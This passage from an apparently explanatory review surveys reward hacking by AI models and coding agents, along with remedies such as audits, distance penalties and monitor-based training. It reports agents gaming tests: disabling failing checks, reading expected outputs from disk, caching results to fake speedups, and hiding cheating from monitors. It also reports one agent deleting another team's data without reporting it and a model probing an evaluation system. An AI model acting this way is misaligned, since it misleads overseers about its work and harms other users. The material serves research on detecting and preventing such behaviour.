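Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR show the behaviour. None of the eight models they class as trained without it took a shortcut. But two of the three OLMo models also took none, although they were trained with RLVR, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained because the company has not published this. The closest comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer run of RLVR in the same set-up. Shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, which fits the conclusion, but the number is small and comes from a single attempt at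 each task.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the label check and the other with the check that uses renamed trains. In the first run, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that training with a label check can produce the shortcut, at least in one run of one small model, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 Nano learned it that way.

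The renaming test detects only answers that depend on names. A rule that describes each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would pass the test, but could still just list the trains one by one. A count of zero shortcuts therefore doesn't prove that a model found the general pattern.

### Code that passes its tests but is hard to change

Software tests leave a similar gap, because two programs with identical outputs can differ greatly in how hard they are to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests 15 coding agents on 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. After the first stage, the agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements. In one problem, it builds a search tool for Python files, then has to support other languages and more complex kinds of search. If it wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first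 version, it will have a lot to rewrite.

The agents saw neither the tests nor the two measures of code quality. The first measure, erosion, shows how far complexity has piled up in large functions. Each function f has a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function and is roughly one more than its number of decision points. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code.

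Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 0.8. If a programmer splits the large function into three, each with a complexity of 6 and 36 lines, erosion drops to zero because no function is above the cut-off of 10. The program can behave as before, so testing its outputs would not reveal the improvement. The cut-off would also make erosion a poor reward, since a policy could bring erosion to zero by keeping every function at a complexity of exactly 10.

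Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. When Orlanski and colleagues asked the agents for better code, the first version was better, but later versions deteriorated just as fast.

These runs only partly show a score holding steady while the structure decays, because the scores fell too. The share of stages at which agents passed the tests of core functions dropped from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

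Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, separate the two kinds of failure more clearly. They wrote 21 small C++ projects with a change request for each, and checked the results with ordinary tests and a hidden check of the design. In one project, the agent has to make a function called add work, in three steps, for whole numbers, two kinds of decimal number and very large whole numbers.

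In 17 of 23 configurations (combinations of a model and a way of running it), the model wrote a separate copy of the function for each type of number. Every copy returns a + b, so the code passes all the tests. The design check rejects this code because each further type will need another copy. The check accepts a template, a single definition that C++ can apply to any suitable type.

Some programmers would defend the copies, which are one line each and easy to read. A template also accepts types that nobody intended, such as text, which C++ would join together. The example shows that tests can't distinguish the designs, but which is better depends on what the project will need later.

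Across all projects and configurations, 64 of 483 results passed every test but failed the design check. About 175 passed both, so roughly 27% of the results that passed the tests had a design fault by this standard. Zhu and colleagues chose the projects to expose such faults, so the share in everyday work could be quite different.

### What the next task inherits

If poor structure matters, it should make later work on the code harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested this with 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. They had the same agent do the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from code where the developers had made the earlier changes and once from code where the agent had made them itself. They used the same hidden tests for both runs.

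Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. The agents' own code already failed at least one earlier test in two thirds of these starts, and only 1.9% of the tasks started from such failing code ended with every test passing.

Pan and colleagues then looked only at cases where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. In these cases the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Most of the disadvantage therefore came from earlier tasks that the agent had failed or later broken, and hidden faults in working code added nothing measurable.

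This weakens the case that erosion soon makes code harder for agents to extend, but does not refute it. Pan and colleagues followed each project for only three changes, with a median size of 17 lines in the developers' versions. Poor structure may take longer to cause trouble, and it may hinder people more than agents. For tasks of this size, though, an agent that fixed its failing tests would avoid most of the loss, even if its code stayed untidy.

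Failures can be hard to detect, even with automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code contributions as if deciding whether to accept them. The Decoder reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that had passed the automated tests. Many of those they would have rejected had functional errors and did not fix the original problem.

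### How often test suites accept wrong work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a set of code changes), which counts as correct if it passes a selection of the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. A patch can therefore break something else and still pass.

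Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem, then compared how the patches behaved with how the developers' fix behaved. The first version reported that a wrong patch passed the tests in 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%), but in three of those 14 the only patches that passed were the correct fix. The corrected rate is 22.4% when Claude Sonnet 4 writes the patches and 57.8% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 does.

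The 22.4% and 57.8% rates both come from attackers that had seen part of the real fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without that information, the stronger attacker succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. A patch can also behave differently from the developers' fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on cases described in the original problem lowers the 22.4% to 8.2% and the 57.8% to 21.8%.

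These figures describe what the tests allow. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what agents submit when nobody asks them to cheat. They wrote stronger tests and ran them on patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. In an example from the *SWE-ABS* conference slides, a fix had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

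Stronger tests also give wrong results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the developers' solution. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches, all for the Django project, after that revision. Eight of the 60 patches that the stronger tests had marked wrong were correct, and three of the 30 marked correct were wrong.

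Rajan also examined patches used as training data. The SWE-smith data set's developers had released 5,016 records of agents at work. They had kept these records because the final patch passed the tests, and had then trained a coding model on them. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the correct fixes. On a case described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix, and a model reviewing the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a prepared table.

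In Khalifa and colleagues' number-puzzle experiment, some models learned to cheat when only 1.2% of their training examples had evaded the test. But many of the wrong patches may be ordinary mistakes rather than evasions.

The rates below measure different things, so they don't contradict one another.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a patch behaving differently from the real fix | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49, depending on the attacker |
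| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches from leading agents that stronger tests reject | 19.78% of 11,041 |
| Rajan | Passing patches in one training set that a model judged wrong | 6.9% of 873 |
| METR | Passing patches that maintainers would not accept | About half |

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend heavily on the method, even for a single benchmark. On DeepSWE, a newer set of coding tasks, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%. This is a lower bound, because a patch counted only if it failed on a stated requirement and three model reviews all called it wrong. Rajan reports that another auditing method, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. *Veritas* (2026) submitted correct fixes with one piece removed, and the official checks for 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks still gave full marks.

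Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models solved inconsistently and, according to Rajan, found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired set and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. In one case, a security option was supposed to block untrusted arguments, but the patch blocked only the two that appeared in the tests.

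Models may pass leaky tasks at a high rate without exploiting the leaks. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could pass with a wrong patch than on others of similar difficulty. The gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks that Claude could pass by any means, including with the correct fix. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from some tasks being easier to pass. When Rajan combined three attacks, a modest extra effect remained.

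### What testers count as cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the records of agents' actions in its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. NIST's *Background* explains that this definition does not depend on the model's intent. It also reports that METR had earlier seen models try to alter tests or scoring code and to find existing answers, often successfully.

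Language models reviewed CAISI's records, and people then checked each case of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles with a secret string as the answer, 0.3% of attempts succeeded through cheating, for example by finding a published solution online. On an internal set of tasks that required exploiting a particular software flaw, the rate was 4.8%. On one of these tasks, CAISI found that GPT-4o had kept sending random data to the target server until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this as a successful attack.

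CAISI found that 0.2% of five models' attempts on SWE-bench Verified succeeded by gaming the tests. All five cases came from o4-mini, a rate of 1.0% for that model. In one case, it disabled a failing check instead of fixing the cause of the failure. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded that way.

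These figures are lower bounds, and a later study of Cybench found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and reported that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all attempts, but that explains only part of the gap. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5% of attempts and solved 26.1% without cheating, so they passed 15.4% by cheating, about 50 times CAISI's figure. The two studies also tested different models under different conditions. In Kouremetis's tests, the share of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions against it, so the wording of a prompt can change a model's rate several times over.

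*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. AISI counts attempts even if they fail. Every model it tested on hacking tasks cheated at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. One test had no solution because AISI had misconfigured it, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert, but AISI says it did no damage.

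How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success, although the higher figure is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

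The widest spread between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI and Anthropic models accounting for the seven lowest. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ widely between models from the same company.

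Gray Swan's definition is broader than CAISI's. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not file a report. That may be serious misconduct, but it is a different fault from writing code to satisfy a weak test, and a combined rate counts both together.

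Reports from ordinary users are even less useful for estimating how often agents cheat. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The collectors did not verify the incidents, and nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many users never noticed that their agent had cheated.

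### Training, setting and concealment

Differences between models in the same test are some evidence that training affects cheating. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and takes this as a sign that training methods shape the behaviour. But the models it tested differed in many ways at once, and a test of finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward. Isolating that effect requires a comparison like Helff and colleagues', in which two training runs differ only in the verifier.

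The setting can also change behaviour without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' submitted work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

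The models had the same training in every condition, so these differences came from what the agents saw. Some agents may have taken the statement about visible tests as the real definition of success. Training could still have made them more likely to exploit such an opportunity, but the experiments do not test that.

It is harder to establish whether a model is hiding anything. Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule, in which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. They suggest that optimisation may have encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut. But a label check gives the same reward for a plain list, and the task asked for a rule, so the model may have been following the required format.

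Asking the model does not settle the matter either. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said the action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In those cases the models were not acting out of ignorance, but this does not show that they were trying to avoid detection.

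Indifference is a simpler explanation than hiding for the decline in code quality, because the agents in *SlopCodeBench* never saw the quality scores and were asked only for a solution. The storage example is more ambiguous, because an agent may expect a worse result if it reports a deletion. As in the accounts example, a tester could distinguish hiding from indifference by changing only whether the agent expects an inspection.

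## Which changes to checking and training have been shown to help

Because the training record does not show which accepted answers are wrong, a dependable remedy needs information from outside that record. Some researchers collect true labels for a sample of answers, or keep the policy close to behaviour that people already accept. Others build a checker that covers more of the work, or change the policy's reward when a second check flags its answer.

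### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues add audits to RLVR. An audit takes an answer that the verifier accepted and establishes whether it is really correct, for example by asking an expert. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of questions, and the verifier accepts or rejects each answer.
2. Auditors label a random selection of the accepted answers as correct or wrong.
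3. The training program uses the verifier's verdicts to work out the ordinary update, which is the change to the parameters that raises acceptance fastest.
4. It uses the audited errors to work out the change that would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest.
5. It removes any part of this second change that runs along the ordinary update, multiplies the rest by a weight λ, and subtracts it.

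Subtracting the whole second change would amount to penalising the policy for each audited error, which can also make correct answers rarer because the same parameters produce both. Once the program has removed the overlap, the correction does not affect how fast acceptance rises. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

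Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one step adds 0.6 percentage points to the probability of an accepted error and 0.4 to that of a correct answer. Raising the second by one step adds 0.3 points to the probability of an accepted error and subtracts 0.3 from that of a correct answer. Because the second does not change total acceptance, ordinary training moves only the first and the correction moves only the second. The table covers the case where auditors catch every accepted error, with weights (2 for the fine and 10 for the correction) chosen so that both reduce errors equally.

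| Update | Correct answers | Accepted errors | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| With a fine for audited errors | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| With the audit correction | +1.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

Let v be the ordinary update, e the direction in which accepted errors rise fastest, and e′ the part of e at right angles to v. The correction makes accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common if

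λ × ‖e′‖² > e · v.

The left side is the rate at which the correction removes errors, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training adds them. In the example, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.6, and any weight above 6.7 would be enough to make the left side larger. If raising acceptance and raising errors required almost the same change to the parameters, e′ would be close to zero and the correction would have almost no effect.

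The pressure toward errors can also persist. If it never exceeds D, and the correction keeps at least a minimum strength κ, Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share at time t is at most

q₀e^(−λκt) + (D ÷ 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where q₀ is the starting share. The first term fades with time but the second does not, so some errors may remain, though a larger weight lowers the ceiling. These guarantees assume exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces. Partial audits still help if they lead to a correction that points roughly the same way as the full one.

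In the artificial task with eight prompts, the correction with full auditing made correct answers more common and accepted errors rarer throughout the run. A penalty with the same weight at first made both correct answers and accepted errors rarer. The researchers then returned to the digit-replacement task, where ordinary RLVR had left Qwen2-0.5B giving answers that were almost always wrong and almost always accepted. These results are averages over five runs of 20 rounds.

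| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary RLVR | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Fine | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Fine | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Audit correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audit correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Audit correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 labels per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing. The correction improved accuracy faster than the simpler fine. With full auditing, it had reached 85.0% accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, while the fine had reached 65.6%. But the fine ended up at least as accurate, so most of the benefit seems to come from the labels rather than the geometry.

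This was a favourable test. Every prompt contained the same kind of misleading hint, so a label on one error also helped with the others. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start; if only one in 100 had been wrong, 72 random audits would have found fewer than one error on average. A program also supplied free labels without mistakes, whereas experts are expensive and sometimes wrong.

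### Staying close to a known policy

Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy, much as they do when they stop training early. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask when such a limit protects the true reward. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

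One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under human driving. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation did not predict the outcome.

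Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. If gains over the base policy are in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward has gained at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound on the gain is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The result suggests penalising the square root of χ² during training, with a smaller penalty when the proxy correlates better with the true reward.

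The usual drift penalty in RLHF compares what the trained policy and the base policy do in a given situation, but not which situations they get into. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the states the two policies reach rises as this happens.

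The table compares true rewards in three simulators, where higher is better. Each figure for a trained policy is the median of five runs, using the best penalty weight tried. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on outputs | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
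| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. The new penalty also closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic one. These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because the researchers chose the best weight using the true reward, which a developer would not have. The theory gives a formula for the weight, but it requires an estimate of r. The method also needs a second network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate how far the visited states have shifted.

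For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. That leaves only the choice of divergence. The χ² version scored 16.94 and the usual one 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between the two kinds of penalty to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

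*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) later trained three policies in each of its small gridworlds: a safe one, one that hacked the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. It then tested whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. In nine of 16 combinations of gridworld, penalty and way of choosing actions, no such weight existed for any of the ten seeds, while in two combinations one existed for all ten.

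For example, suppose the safe policy has a proxy score of 10, the good policy scores 14 at a distance of 4 from it, and the hacking policy scores 20 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 1, and beats the hacking one only if the penalty is above 6, so no single penalty favours it over both. When doing the task well requires behaviour almost as unfamiliar as cheating, a distance penalty that suppresses cheating also suppresses good performance.

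Some newer methods restrict something other than the policy's behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but not changes in its answers. Across three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the usual drift penalty limits how much a policy can learn, and instead penalises steep reward gradients to steer training toward regions where the proxy should be accurate. Moya and colleagues tried this penalty in their artificial task, and accepted errors still increased.

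### From combined reward models to stronger graders

Early attempts to improve the checker mostly concerned RLHF. Developers trained several reward models and combined their scores, such as by taking the average or the lowest, so that an answer had to score well with all of them. In 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help to limit over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Combining scores removes mistakes that the models make independently, but not those they share. For example, if three reward models all overrate padding and give a padded answer 8, 8 and 9, even the lowest score is too high.

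Where a program can judge the work, developers have more options. They can audit a verifier before training to find out which faults it misses, then change the check. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe how they did this for a benchmark of 69 programming tasks with 574 steps in total, in which an agent keeps extending its own code. They treated the agent's code as potentially hostile and used three defences against memorised answers:

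- Fresh inputs: for tasks about speed, the grader generates inputs at grading time, and uses different ones to test correctness and to measure speed.
- Held-back cases: agents get some public tests to work with, but in most tasks the grader uses others.
- Altered public tests: where an official test suite is already public, the grader also runs changed versions with new expected outputs. For the Ethereum blockchain, for example, it changes the account balances and the limits on computation.

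Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own graders. In one task, an agent had to speed up a cryptographic library. One attack stored the output for each input and returned it on repeated calls, which made one function appear 194 times faster. The reference solution made it 38 times faster. The grader now changes the input slightly on every timed call. In another task, a program read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 cases, so the grader now runs submitted code without permission to read those outputs. It also rebuilds each program from source and gives no credit if the program fails to build or some tests do not run.

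Held-back cases also catch honest mistakes. In one task, a web-page layout program written by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden ones. More generally, when an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the grader failed the step 57% of the time.

These results show that particular attacks worked and that the team blocked them. The team did not run the same agents against weaker graders, so we can't tell how much cheating the defences prevent. It also did not train a policy using these graders, and thousands of training steps might uncover an attack that nobody had thought of.

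Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some graders may still miss a fault or reject valid work. They also cannot rule out that models remember the public projects behind the tasks, and 13 of the 69 tasks allow internet access. The graders mostly test a program from the outside to avoid penalising unusual but correct designs, so they largely cannot detect the tangled or duplicated code that *SlopCodeBench* measured. Strong grading also takes a lot of work. Each task needed two rounds of expert review and a reference solution for every step, and one of those solutions ran to about 37,000 lines.

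Another option is to remove the part of the output where a policy can hide information, as the low-pass filter did for generated images of cell nuclei, but this requires knowing which part that is.

### Penalising, screening and prompting

A developer who cannot repair the checker can add a monitor, a second check that flags apparent cheating, and change the reward for flagged answers. *Steering RL Training* (2025), which also led to a 2026 conference paper, compared several ways of doing this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate flaw. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and if the model's answer defined a function with the same name, the model's version replaced the real one.

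Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It typically discovered the flaw within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it cheated in about 79% of its answers to test problems. The researchers tried three remedies, with three seeds for each set-up:

- Penalty: subtract the value of a correct answer from the reward for each flagged answer.
- Screening: leave flagged answers out of the update.
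- Inoculation prompting: encourage the model to exploit flaws during training, then remove that instruction when testing it.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the flaw, which surprised the researchers. Screening was less effective because it removed the reward for a flagged answer without discouraging related habits. The screened model kept replacing the test function in otherwise correct answers, and did so more often over time.

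Results with imperfect monitors varied from run to run. Most runs either avoided cheating altogether or ended with a rate of 40% to 60%. Cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. That penalty run used a monitor that was right 90% of the time, and the reward explains why it failed. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, and a successful cheat earned 3.5. A penalty of 3 applied to nine cheats in ten left an average of

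0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

so cheating still paid better than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. But it would also have fallen more heavily on honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

Those mistakes are the method's main drawback. Models solved fewer problems after training when the monitor was less accurate, with correlations of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. A language-model judge that was right only about half the time still caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalising the answers it flagged gave some protection, but the model learned significantly less about programming. When the judge was used for screening instead, two of the three runs ended in cheating.

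Inoculation prompting helped only modestly. The rate of cheating in the final test was low in some runs and close to 100% in others, and the prompt that protected best against cheating also reduced coding performance the most.

Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. In an earlier study, a penalty based on a probe prevented cheating in all three runs, but three seeds turned out to be too few. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten seeds and trained for twice as long, and most runs with a probe or judge penalty ended in cheating. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same flaw, while the main probe in the new study was trained on other kinds of data.

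A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Four language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to remain more effective as training went on. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the standard judge and about 12% before training. Simulated monitors with purely random errors did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, which matches the earlier finding that random mistakes do fairly little harm. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but at the heaviest setting 40% of runs collapsed and gave almost only wrong answers.

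A simpler change was to train on easier problems. When the model could solve about 20% of the training problems at the start, every unmonitored run learned to cheat. When it could solve 49%, only 60% of runs did, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference. The effect of difficulty fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies learned to exploit tricks only on hard problems.

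Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a more sensitive and more capable judge in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the flaw rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, cheating fell by 23.2 points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw, without loss of performance. In a biography task that rewarded detail, invented facts fell by 86.2 points. The corresponding changes for a probe worked in the medical task but reduced invented facts by only 9 points. From all three tasks, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. They tested only one four-billion-parameter model and knew in advance what form the cheating would take.

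In the number puzzle where the policy could edit its own test, Khalifa and colleagues compared similar remedies. Flat penalties and inoculation prompting both brought cheating below 20%. Prompting worked faster, but it lowered the true reward early in training and the reward only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it recovered and kept improving. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero and led to a true reward of about 0.78 out of 1. Developers have to filter the data only once, but they need a check that can identify the few passing solutions that cheated.
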